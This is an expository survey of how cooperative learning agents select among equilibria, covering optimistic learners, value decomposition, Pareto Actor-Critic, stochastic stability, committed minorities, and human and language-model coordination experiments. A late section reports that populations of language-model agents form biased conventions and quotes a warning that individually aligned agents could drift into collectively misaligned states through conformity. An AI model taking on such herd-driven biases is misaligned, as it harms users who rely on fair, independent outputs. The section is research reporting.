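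Lauer and Riedmiller added a rule for ties, under which an agent changes its preferred action only when its highest estimate rises. In the penalty game, the agents receive 10 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 3. The first time they receive 10, each adopts the action it has just used. Receiving 10 later from the other matching pair doesn't raise either agent's highest estimate, so both keep their preferred actions.

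*Hysteretic learning*, by Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues, is less extreme. It uses a high learning rate when a reward is above the current estimate and a low one when it is below. *Lenient learning* ignores most low rewards at first and gradually stops doing so. The table shows the value the row player in the climbing game would estimate for each action after long experience with a random partner. The third column uses a simple form of leniency in which the agent tries an action three times and counts only the best result. The fourth uses hysteretic learning with an upward rate ten times the downward one.

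| Action | Average reward | Best of three tries | Hysteretic estimate | Best reward ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 11 |
| 2 | −5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |

All three remedies rank action 1 first for both players. But if the upward rate is only twice the downward one, the hysteretic estimates are −1.6, −0.8 and 2.5, and action 3 ranks first again.

The main weakness of this approach is that when rewards are random, an optimistic learner can't tell a partner's mistake from bad luck. Suppose the match on action 2 pays 14 half the time and 0 the other half, so it still averages 7. Distributed Q-learning values action 2 at 14, above the 11 for action 1, so the agents settle on action 2. Hysteretic learning reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the ten-to-one rates, an agent whose partner always chose action 2 would value that action at 12.7.

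Lenient learning addresses this by changing how the agent treats low rewards over time. Early on, low rewards mostly reflect partners who haven't learned yet, so the agent should disregard them. Later, partners behave more steadily and the average reward becomes informative. Wei and Luke compared their version with distributed, hysteretic and other learners on repeated and multi-step games, and it was in the top-ranked group more often than any other method. Timing is still a risk. If two agents have already settled on a matching pair of actions that only looked good because of luck, a more accurate estimate of its value won't make them leave it, because switching alone to action 1 still yields −30.

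*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this idea on two agents in a small grid. They do best if both stay at position 2, but a slip to a neighbouring position brings a penalty of 10. Position 4 gives a smaller reward, but slips there do little harm. Agents that maximised the plain expected reward mostly settled at position 4, even though the experiment gave them exact values instead of estimates. An optimistic update moved them towards position 2.

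### Using the whole payoff table

Agents that can see each other's actions can also estimate the payoff table and then aim for its best cell. Claus and Boutilier tried this in the penalty game with a penalty of 10. Agents that valued each action by the highest payoff it could earn did poorly, because two cells tied for best and the agents often aimed for different ones. Agents that also considered how likely the partner was to play the matching action reached a payoff of 10 every time. So did agents that blended the highest payoff with the ordinary average, and these received fewer penalties while learning.

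In *optimal adaptive learning*, which Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2002, agents first estimate the reward table and replace it with a simpler one, in which near-best joint choices are worth 1 and all others 0. They then use recent play to settle on one of the choices worth 1. In the climbing game, the simplified table has a single 1, in the top left cell, and the penalties of 30 become 0 like every other reward. Wei and Luke report that this method is guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium in cooperative games, under some conditions on the rewards. Averaging many observations of the same cell also deals with ordinary random rewards. However, every agent has to observe all the others and store a table that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

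### Content and discontent agents

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, proposed a rule under which agents see only their own actions and payoffs and needn't know that other agents exist. One intended use was a wind farm, where each turbine's wake affects the others in ways that engineers can't predict well.

Each agent remembers a usual action and the payoff it normally brings, and is either content or discontent. Payoffs u lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small number, and c is a constant larger than the number of agents.

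1. A content agent repeats its usual action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another.
2. If its action and payoff are the same as usual, it stays content.
3. If either has changed, it adopts the new action and payoff as its usual ones. It is then content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.
4. A discontent agent picks an action at random each round, and becomes content with the result with probability ε^(1−u).

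A discontent agent is therefore much more likely to become content after a high payoff. Suppose we divide the payoffs in the three-agent game by 10, so that all-A gives 0.8 and all-B gives 0.6, and set ε to 0.01. When all three agents are discontent and choose A, they all become content with probability (0.01^0.2)³, or about 0.063. When they choose B, the probability is about 0.004. The agents leave either state about equally rarely, so over the long run they spend roughly 16 times as long at all-A. As ε approaches 0, the share of time they spend away from the best joint choice also approaches zero.

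Marden and colleagues proved this for games with any payoffs, where "best" means the highest total payoff, whether or not the outcome is an equilibrium. They require only that any group of agents can affect someone outside it by changing its actions. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, present a related rule that favours efficient equilibria. They stress that the agents spend most of their time in such an equilibrium but don't converge to it, and they cite a proof that no rule with finite memory and so little information can converge to one in general games.

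The guarantee has two practical problems. With three agents and ε at 0.01, a content agent experiments less than once in a million rounds, so a team that starts at all-B will probably stay there for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The rule also compares payoffs exactly, so if rewards are even slightly random, a content agent sees a different payoff in almost every round and keeps becoming discontent even when no agent has changed its action.

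### Splitting the team's value into individual values

Large teams can't store a value for every joint choice, so in many current methods the agents learn a value for each of their own actions and a rule for combining these values into a team estimate. In Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN), the rule is a sum. In QMIX, it can be any *monotonic* function, meaning that the team estimate never falls when an individual value rises. Both rules let each agent choose its own highest-valued action after training, and the resulting joint choice will have the highest team estimate.

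The drawback of monotonicity is that each agent must rank its actions in the same order whatever its partners do. In the climbing game, the row player's best action is 1 if the column player chooses 1, and 2 if the column player chooses 2 or 3. No monotonic function can represent both facts, so training produces a compromise that depends on which joint actions the agents have tried.

If the agents have tried all nine cells equally often, the sum of individual agent values with the smallest squared error estimates the top left cell at −9.2 (its true value is 11) and the bottom right at 8.8 (its true value is 5). Both agents therefore choose action 3, as independent learners do early in training.

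Representing the payoffs badly doesn't always lead to a bad choice. A sum can't represent Hi-Lo correctly, but the closest sum still gives High the larger value. In the three-agent game, the closest sum favours B. Later methods such as QTRAN and QPLEX relax the restriction. However, *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) reports that they don't always achieve higher returns than the simpler methods.

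### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues' own method changes what each agent assumes about its partners during training. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates how good actions are. Ordinary versions judge an action by how it does with the partners' current behaviour. Pareto Actor-Critic judges it as if the partners would respond with whatever actions suit it best:

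1. All the agents act on their current policies and record what happens.
2. The critic uses these records to estimate the value of each joint choice.
3. For each of an agent's actions, the method searches the partners' possible actions for the combination with the highest estimate.
4. The actor shifts probability towards actions whose best combination has a high value.

In the climbing game, once the critic is accurate, the row player's actions have values of 11, 7 and 5 however the column player currently behaves. The method takes the maximum over estimated averages, whereas distributed Q-learning takes it over single rewards, so the method should cope better with random rewards. Choosing the maximum still favours estimates that happen to be too high. Christianos and colleagues found that this hurt performance when the critic was trained using only one step of actual rewards, and largely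 corrected the problem by using more steps.

The assumption about partners is reasonable when all the agents train with the same method and share a best outcome. After training, each agent acts independently on what it observes. The table shows which methods reached a best equilibrium in the matrix games, with five training runs per method. The three-agent climbing game gives a reward of 11 if all the agents choose action 1, and the penalty game has a penalty of 100.

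| | Climbing, two agents | Climbing, three agents | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pareto Actor-Critic** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Its pairwise version** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Friend Q-learning** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **QPLEX** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **MAPPO and MAA2C** | No | No | Yes |

Like Pareto Actor-Critic, Friend Q-learning assumes that partners will choose whatever is best, but it has no policy network. In the penalty game, one of its agents sometimes chose action 1 while the other chose action 3, and they got −100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to its policy network. That explanation seems incomplete, because Pareto Actor-Critic's assumption about partners makes actions 1 and 3 look equally good. The standard actor-critic methods MAPPO and MAA2C succeeded in the penalty game, which is surprising because actions 1 and 3 average −30 against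 a random partner. Their success suggests that relative overgeneralisation is a strong tendency but not a certainty.

The results were similar in games with several steps. In Boulder Push, two agents must push a boulder together and lose 0.1 if one pushes alone. Pareto Actor-Critic scored highest, after a long period of negative scores in which its agents kept trying to cooperate. VDN and QMIX also learned the task, but less reliably. In a foraging game with a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt to collect food, only Pareto Actor-Critic and its pairwise version scored well above zero with two agents. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1, while the pairwise version and MAPPO reached about 0.6.

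The search in step 3 becomes impractical in large teams. With ten agents and four actions each, every agent has to consider 262,144 combinations of the others' actions. The pairwise version avoids this search by adding up values for individual agents and pairs. It can't represent a benefit that appears only when three agents act together, which probably explains why it failed in the three-agent climbing game. Christianos and colleagues ran it with seven and nine agents in the video game StarCraft, but those tasks had no risky best equilibrium and other methods also solved them.

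### Games with several steps

Most real tasks take many steps, so an action's value depends on what the team does later. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) offers a general way to extend selection rules for one-step games to this setting. A critic estimates the long-term value of every joint action in each situation. The agents treat these values as the payoff table of a one-step game and apply a selection rule to it.

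The argument works backwards from the last step. That step is an ordinary game, so the learning rule selects the equilibrium it normally would. The average payoff then converges, which fixes the values for the step before, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first step. With Marden and colleagues' rule, the agents end up with the highest total payoff. Log-linear learning, in which players mostly choose good responses but sometimes make mistakes, selects the outcome with the highest potential, which for a team is also the best outcome.

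The two rules can lead to different outcomes when agents have different payoffs. Zhang and colleagues ran each rule 100 times for 10,000 updates in a two-stage stag hunt. Log-linear learning moved towards Hare and the other rule towards Stag. This difference doesn't matter for a team with one common payoff, but the other limits that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge still apply. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no bound on how long that takes. Agents must also observe one another's actions and store a value for every joint choice in every situation, which for ten agents with four actions each means more than a million values per situation. Any condition that the one-step rule needs must also hold in every situation.

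*Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports how often trained teams settled on a worse equilibrium in Chainball, a simplified ball game with 11 positions, each with its own payoff table. The researchers trained pairs of agents to attack or defend, then combined them into teams of four and trained them further. In the position nearest the opponents' goal, the team's most likely joint action was suboptimal in 54 per cent of 48 runs, and 58 per cent of those suboptimal actions were Pareto-dominated equilibria. In the next position, the most likely action was suboptimal in 23 per cent of runs, and 91 per cent of those actions were Pareto-dominated equilibria. Teams therefore settled on a worse equilibrium in roughly 31 per cent of runs in the first position and 21 per cent in the second.

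At the other end of the field, 90 per cent of the most likely joint actions were suboptimal, but only 7 per cent of those suboptimal actions were equilibria. The teams seldom reached that end, so lack of practice may explain most of the errors there. To reduce the damage from exploration, Fosong and colleagues had agents explore less in positions where earlier training had made them competent. This improved results in Chainball and a cooking game.

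### Recent work on the direction of learning

The climbing game is still a standard test. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses both it and the penalty game. According to *QSIM* (2026), many algorithms still get stuck at safer equilibria or fail to stay at the best one.

Two recent papers help separate the reasons why agents settle on a worse equilibrium. One possible reason is sampling error, since agents estimate the gradient from a limited number of joint actions, which may be unrepresentative. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) coordinates the sampling to reduce this error, and tests the method on the climbing and penalty games, Boulder Push, foraging and 21 two-action games. But it also points out that if the expected gradient leads to a worse equilibrium, the agents will go there even without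 sampling error. This happens in the three-agent game at p = 1/2, where the exact gradient points towards B, so more data would only make the agents more certain to reach all-B.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies Meta-MAPG, a method that changes the policy gradient so that each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will affect what its partners learn. An agent that expects its partners to learn from its choice of A has a reason to choose A now, even at a loss. The paper proves that agents using Meta-MAPG are more likely to enter the basin of a chosen set of equilibria, such as the payoff-dominant ones, than agents using an ordinary policy gradient. The proof assumes that, in the starting region, the correction for partners' learning points towards those equilibria.

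None of these corrections helps much if the agents never come across the best joint choice. An optimistic learner has to see a high reward before it can remember it, and a critic needs examples to learn from. Two agents choosing at random in the climbing game find the payoff of 11 about once in nine rounds. If ten agents have four actions each and only one combination works, they find it about once in a million rounds. Christianos and colleagues estimate that a simple foraging task for ten agents on a 20-by-20 grid could have 10²⁶ situations to explore.

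## Mistakes, noise and the long-run survival of conventions

Agents that always choose a best response never leave an equilibrium where anyone who deviates alone does worse, so where they start determines which equilibrium lasts. Real agents make mistakes, experiment and misread each other. If they keep doing so, the group will eventually leave any convention, good or bad, so it is more useful to ask how much time it spends at each.

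### Counting mistakes

Two models from 1993 formalise how mistakes affect which conventions survive in the long run. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, the members of a finite population play each other in pairs, move towards strategies that are doing well, and occasionally choose another strategy by mistake. In Peyton Young's model, players respond to a sample of recent plays and also make mistakes. A convention is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time that play spends there does not shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake does.

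Finding the stable convention mostly means counting the mistakes needed to leave each one. Suppose 100 people play Hi-Lo with one another, and everyone is on Low. High becomes the better reply once more than a third of the others choose it, so about 34 people must err at once to move the population to High. Moving it back to Low takes about 67 simultaneous mistakes. If each mistake has the same small probability ε, the move to High has a probability of roughly ε³⁴ and the move back roughly ε⁶⁷. As ε shrinks, the population spends nearly all its time on High.

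According to Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium in coordination games with two players and two actions. When the two players have a common payoff, their best equilibrium is always the risk-dominant one, so both models select it.

This result doesn't extend to three agents. In the three-agent game, the payoffs are 6, 3, 0 and 8 when zero, one, two and three agents choose A, respectively. At each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action, choosing its best response with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε.

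1. At all-A, suppose one agent slips to B. The payoff falls to 0. If either agent still on A revises next, its best response is B, which raises the payoff to 3, and the last agent on A then follows. One mistake can undo all-A.
2. At all-B, suppose one agent slips to A. The payoff falls to 3, and neither of the others gains by joining it. The agent goes back to B when it next revises.
3. If a second agent slips to A before that happens, the payoff falls to 0. The agent still on B may now revise, and A is its best response. Undoing all-B takes two mistakes.

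All-B is therefore stochastically stable, and the team mostly gets 6 when it could get 8. The long-run ratio of time at all-A to time at all-B is exactly ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.01, the team spends about 96 per cent of its time at all-B and 1 per cent at all-A.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

Equal mistake probabilities are an odd assumption here. A mistake lowers the team's payoff by 8 from all-A but by only 3 from all-B, so an agent that notices payoffs at all would presumably take more care when everyone is playing A.

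*Log-linear learning* builds this in. A randomly chosen agent calculates the payoff from each of its actions, given what the others are doing, and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T). T measures noise. The agent chooses almost at random when T is very large and almost always chooses a best response when T is close to zero. At T = 1, an agent makes a mistake about once in 3,000 revisions when everyone is playing A and about once in 21 when everyone is playing B.

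Under this rule, the long-run probability of each joint choice a in an identical-interest game is proportional to exp(u(a)/T), where u is the common payoff. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, credits this result to Lawrence Blume. To see why it holds, suppose two joint choices a and b differ only in one agent's action. When that agent revises, it moves from a to b with probability exp(u(b)/T)/Z and from b to a with probability exp(u(a)/T)/Z, where Z is the same in both because it depends only on the other agents' actions. If the probabilities of a and b are in proportion to exp(u(a)/T) and exp(u(b)/T), moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the proportions persist.

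For the three-agent game at T = 1, all-A has weight e⁸, or about 2,981, and all-B has weight e⁶, or about 403. The three joint choices with one agent on A have a total weight of 60, and the three with two agents on A have a total weight of 3. All-A therefore has probability 0.86 and all-B has probability 0.12. At T = 0.5, the probability of all-A rises to 0.98.

The payoffs and the order of moves are the same as before. Only the price of a mistake has changed:

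| | Leaving all-A | Leaving all-B | Convention that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of mistakes needed** | 1 | 2 | all-B |
| **Payoff lost through mistakes** | 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | all-A |

To move from one equilibrium to the other, the team must pass through the same low point, where the payoff is 0. Under log-linear learning, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium depends on how far the payoff must fall to reach that point, and the fall is always larger from the equilibrium with the higher payoff. When all mistakes are equally likely, the difficulty depends on the number of mistakes needed, which is unrelated to how high the equilibrium payoff is.

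The formula gives the best joint choice a higher probability than any other single joint choice, but the others combined can be more likely. Suppose 20 agents get 8 if all choose A, 6 if all choose B and 0 otherwise. More than a million joint choices give 0, so at T = 1 the team is at all-A only 0.3 per cent of the time. T has to fall to about 0.5 before that share reaches 88 per cent. Miękisz (2018), in *Stochastic stability in spatial games*, makes the related point that at any fixed noise level, each exact configuration becomes vanishingly rare as the number of players grows.

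### The noise model decides the answer

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that if mistake probabilities may differ between states, any long-run prediction that was possible without mistakes can be supported by some choice of those probabilities. Their example is a population game in which matching on the first action pays 8, matching on the second pays 6, and a mismatch pays 0 to whoever chose the first action and 4 to the other player. In a large population, leaving the better convention takes errors by about 40 per cent of the players and leaving the worse one about 60 per cent, so equal mistake probabilities select the worse one. But players already getting 8 have no reason to experiment. If mistakes have probability ε^a near the better convention and ε elsewhere, the better convention is selected whenever a is above 3/2, because 40 × 3/2 =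 60.

Making mistakes ten or a hundred times rarer near the good convention would not be enough, because a constant factor drops out as ε goes to zero. The probability of a mistake there has to shrink faster than it does elsewhere. In the three-agent game, a would have to be above 2. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a prediction based on small mistakes is only as good as the account of why people make them. This seems right, and it applies to log-linear learning as much as to competing models.

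Even with log-linear noise, the good result depends on agents being able to choose any action at any time. Shamma gives a game with one common payoff in which this fails:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The best outcome is 10, at D and L. Suppose the column player has to pass through M to move between L and R, as a robot might have to cross the middle of a room. The row player can switch freely.

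1. To leave 10, the row player must slip from D to U, at a cost of 10. The column player can then drift from L to M, where the payoff is also 0, and step up to R. The total cost is 10.
2. To leave 9, the column player must slip from R to M, at a cost of 9. From M it could return to R and get 9 again, so moving on to L for 0 is a second mistake, also costing 9. The row player then switches to D. The total cost is 18.

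The restriction makes the outcome worth 9 harder to leave, so it becomes the stochastically stable one. Without the restriction, the column player could move directly from R to L with a resistance of 9, and the outcome worth 10 would be stochastically stable instead.

Shamma and Jason Marden found a fix in *binary* log-linear learning, where the revising agent compares its current action with only one randomly chosen alternative. At M, a column player that draws L compares 0 with 0, so the second step involves no loss. Leaving the outcome worth 9 then requires a total loss of 9, leaving the one worth 10 still requires a loss of 10, and the best outcome is stable again. The example is uncomfortable for anyone designing a team, because the agents see the right payoffs and share the right goal, yet a small detail of how they consider their options determines which outcome they reach.

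Agents' attitudes to risk can also change which equilibrium is selected. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies agents who value an uncertain payoff R at (1/ρ) log E[exp(ρR)], where E is the average. A positive ρ gives extra weight to good results and a negative ρ to bad ones. In symmetric two-player games with two actions, risk-seeking populations come to favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and risk-averse populations the one whose action has the better worst case. In one of the paper's examples, matching on the first action pays 4, matching on the second pays 3, and a mismatch pays 0 to the player on the first action and 2 to the other. With equal mistakes, the favoured equilibrium switches at a ρ of about 0.28, where agents value an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.5.

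When one equilibrium is best on both counts, it is stable for every ρ. Symmetric pairs with identical payoffs always fall in this class, because both players get the same from a mismatch, so risk attitudes make no difference to them. Risk attitudes can matter in trios. If a large population plays the three-agent game in random groups of three, a similar calculation shows that equal mistakes select all-B at ρ = 0 but all-A once ρ is above about 0.07. The selected equilibrium changes with ρ only because agents don't know whom they will meet. In a fixed team whose members revise one at a time, each agent can see what its partners are doing, so it faces no gamble and behaves the same whatever its ρ.

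Letting agents move together removes the difficulty more directly. In Avrachenkov and Singh's model, randomly formed groups switch together whenever every member gains, but they sometimes make mistakes. In the three-agent game, all three can then go from all-B to all-A in one move, and only all-A is stable.

### How long the wait can be

Stochastic stability describes a long-run limit that the team may not reach in any realistic time. In the Hi-Lo population of 100, suppose everyone revises every period and errs with probability 0.01. The chance that enough of them err at once to leave Low is below one in 10³⁹ per period. A population that starts at Low will therefore almost certainly stay there for any practical length of time, even though Low is not the stochastically stable convention. The number of errors needed grows with the population, so the expected wait to leave Low grows exponentially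 with population size.

In log-linear learning, lower noise increases the long-run share of time spent at the better convention but lengthens the wait to reach it. At noise level T = 1, a three-agent team that starts at all-B takes about 730 revisions on average to reach all-A. Cutting T to 0.5 raises the long-run share of time at all-A from 86 to 98 per cent, but the average wait rises to about 247,000 revisions.

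Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish the long run, in which a population has reached an equilibrium that depends on its history, from the "ultralong run", in which mutations have had time to move it between equilibria. They think best-response models exaggerate how long these moves take. Their agents are "muddlers" who drop an action when its payoff disappoints them and copy someone else, so the learning itself is noisy. A single mutation takes the population off an equilibrium, and noisy learning may then move it to another. Muddlers also sometimes settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium where best responders would choose the risk-dominant one.

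Local contact can greatly shorten the wait, as the economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the Hi-Lo players are arranged in a circle, each plays only with the two people beside them, and everyone starts on Low. If one player switches to High by mistake, each neighbour then has one partner on High and one on Low, and would get 2 by playing High but only 1 by playing Low. If a neighbour revises first, it switches to High, and the two players then support each other while High spreads in both directions. If the player who made the mistake revises first, it returns to Low. One mistake is therefore enough to move the circle to High two times in three, whether the circle has ten players or a million. A group of players on Low in a circle otherwise playing High shrinks from its edges.

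Local contact speeds the spread of whichever convention does better against an even mix of neighbours, which needn't be the better convention overall. In Aumann's stag hunt played around a circle, a hunter with one neighbour playing Stag and the other playing Hare gets 9 in total from Stag and 15 from Hare, so a single mistaken switch to Hare can spread around the whole circle.

Young and Gabriel Kreindler later showed that the wait can also be short without a helpful network, provided that the better convention's advantage is large enough and the players' choices are noisy enough. In Hi-Lo with log-linear choices in a large, well-mixed population, a small increase in noise can make the difference. When the noise level T is 0.30, a population that starts on Low gets stuck with about 6 per cent of its members on High. At T = 0.33, the early mistakes lead enough others to switch that the share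 on High keeps rising and ends above 99 per cent.

### Committed minorities

Random errors have to coincide to overturn a convention. A group that deliberately sticks to an alternative doesn't need the coincidence.

Damon Centola and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention in 2018, with ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, participants met a random partner and proposed a name for a picture, earning money if they matched. The names were all equally good. Once a group had settled on one, the researchers added confederates, about 15 to 35 per cent of the group, who always used another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), reviewing earlier work in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, report that the results support a threshold of 25 per cent, while estimates from theoretical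 models range from 10 to 40 per cent.

Short memories largely explain how a committed quarter of a group can move the rest to an equally good convention, even though following the majority is still more likely to produce a match. Suppose each uncommitted person uses the name they met most often in their last 11 encounters. By luck, some of them meet the minority unusually often and switch for a while, which makes the new name more common for everyone else. In a large population, this becomes self-sustaining once the committed share passes about 24 per cent. With a memory of five encounters, 17 per cent is enough.

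By the same calculation, if people playing Hi-Lo choose a best response to their last 11 encounters, a committed minority of about 9 per cent can move a population from Low to High, while moving it back takes about 44 per cent. Centola's experiment doesn't test how a difference in payoffs affects the threshold, because neither name was better. Thresholds do vary with circumstances. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites 2021 experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted where it would tip.

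### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar naming game with 24 copies of a language model. In each round two agents, paired at random, picked one of ten letters. Both gained the same number of points if they matched and lost the same number if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the group agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

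The letters had equal payoffs, but groups didn't choose them equally often. With the whole alphabet available, individual agents preferred A from the start, and the group followed. Groups could also favour one letter even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a failure. By the third encounter, though, agents with mirror-image histories no longer made mirror-image choices, and repeated play magnified the difference.

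Committed minorities could overturn these conventions too, but displacing a letter that groups tended to favour took a larger minority. The models therefore behaved as if one convention were better, although its payoffs were no higher.

Some critics think that such results may reflect what models learned about naming games from their training data. Ashery and colleagues responded to this objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Recall could plausibly explain why the agents converge, but it less naturally explains biases that differ from model to model.

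Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, took the question of bias further. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five encounters, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. A match paid both agents 100 points and a mismatch cost both 50. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" rose steadily:

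| Agents | Probability of settling on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

In small groups, early luck can lead agents to settle on either word. In large groups the luck averages out, and the outcome depends on the basins of attraction. For most models and word pairs, either the less favoured word was unstable, so that any small departure from it grew, or both words were stable but the favoured one won from the usual starting point. In one case, the group's choice reversed the individual one. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so testing one agent or a handful would have wrongly predicted the result of a large deployment.

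*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports a study with up to 1,000 agents. It attracted press attention in August 2026, including a report by Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. They had no memory, reward or instruction to agree, so strictly speaking they weren't playing a coordination game.

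Most models followed the majority anyway, and the same formula describes how they did so. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first with probability ½[1 + tanh(βm)]. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. The formula is equivalent to log-linear choice with payoffs of m and −m for the two opinions and T equal to 1/β. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Full agreement requires β to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, because otherwise at least one agent nearly always disagrees with the rest.

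For most models β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The time to agree grows logarithmically with group size below the limit and exponentially above it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so it is probably no longer much of a constraint.

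De Marzo told Öz that populations of individually aligned agents could settle into collectively misaligned states through conformity alone. The experiment can't show this directly, because neither opinion was better than the other. None of these language-model studies ranked the options, so they show that populations of models form conventions but give little evidence about whether those conventions are good.

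The formula suggests how the warning could come true, because the stronger pull towards the majority that lets a thousand agents agree also makes it harder for them to abandon a bad agreement. Suppose one option is better, and agents have a constant lean towards it on top of their pull towards the majority. With β at 2, a large population that starts on the worse option stays there unless its agents would choose the better one at least 74 per cent of the time when opinion is evenly split. With β at 3.75, the value De Marzo and colleagues used to match GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour, the threshold is 98 per cent.

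## Experiments with people and language models

When every player receives the same payoff and one option is clearly best, people nearly always choose it. They do much worse in minimum-effort games and stag hunts, which most experiments use, but in these games a player who aims alone for the best outcome earns less than the others. The few experiments with truly identical payoffs suggest that the difficulty there is working out the best outcome the group can actually reach.

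### Hi-Lo, and a third option that looks worse

*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* reports that more than 96 per cent of players coordinate on High in Hi-Lo, a figure it takes from experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in Amsterdam and Nottingham that also tested how people use labels. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) cites the same experiments for the less precise claim that people almost always choose the better of two options. If 96 per cent is the share of individuals who choose High, two people drawn at random both choose it about 92 per cent of the time.

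Faillo and colleagues' own experiment gives a similar figure. At the University of Trento, 126 students each played 18 games, with changing partners and no feedback until the end. Each game showed three circles, labelled with the amounts in euros that the two players would get if both clicked on that circle. If they clicked on different circles, they got nothing. In two of the games, the players' payoffs were identical. When the circles paid 10, 10 and 11, 96 per cent of players chose 11.

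When the three circles paid €10, €10 and €9, only 13.5 per cent of players chose the €9 circle. The two €10 circles differed only in their position on the screen, and players had no common rule for choosing between them. Given how the choices split, two randomly paired players would have earned about €4.10 each on average, whereas they would have earned €9 each if everyone had chosen the €9 circle. A player who switched to that circle alone would have matched about one partner in seven and earned about €1.20 on average, so choosing a €10 circle was the better reply.

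Bardsley and colleagues used similar identical-payoff games, typically with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. The participants also played label-matching games, and in Amsterdam the natural answer to those was often the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues suspect that this got people into the habit of looking for the unique option. If so, the habit greatly helped them coordinate, since the payoffs alone evidently don't make most people look for it.

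A small conflict of interest can help players coordinate. In another of the Trento games, one circle paid the first player 10 and the second 9, another reversed those amounts, and the third paid both players 9. The third circle again offered the lowest total, but 69 per cent chose it, presumably because it was the only equal split, a cue that the game with identical payoffs lacked. By the same calculation as before, randomly paired players would have earned about €4.70 each, more than in the game with identical payoffs, even though the payoffs were lower.

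### Which kind of reasoning people use

Faillo and colleagues designed these games to separate team reasoning from limited-depth reasoning. Team reasoning predicted the third circle in all 18 games. Limited-depth reasoning predicted it in nine games and one of the other circles in the rest. The share of players who chose the third circle ranged from 1.6 to 97.6 per cent.

The test was lenient, since a theory only had to predict correctly whether players would choose the third circle more or less often than the one time in three expected from random choice. Team reasoning passed in 11 games and limited-depth reasoning in 12, and both failed in two. Most people behaved as one theory predicted in some games and as the other predicted in others. Team reasoning did better when the third circle gave both players the same amount, and worse when each of the other circles was better for both players.

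Faillo and colleagues mention one way team reasoning could still explain how people play the game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9. Some players may be naive team reasoners, who aim for a 10 without noticing that their partner may aim for the other one. A more careful player who expects to meet naive partners would avoid the 9 as well. This fits the Trento results, but it doesn't explain why focal points work so much less well when players' interests differ slightly. A player able to use a label in a pure matching game should still be able to use it when a few cents are at stake.

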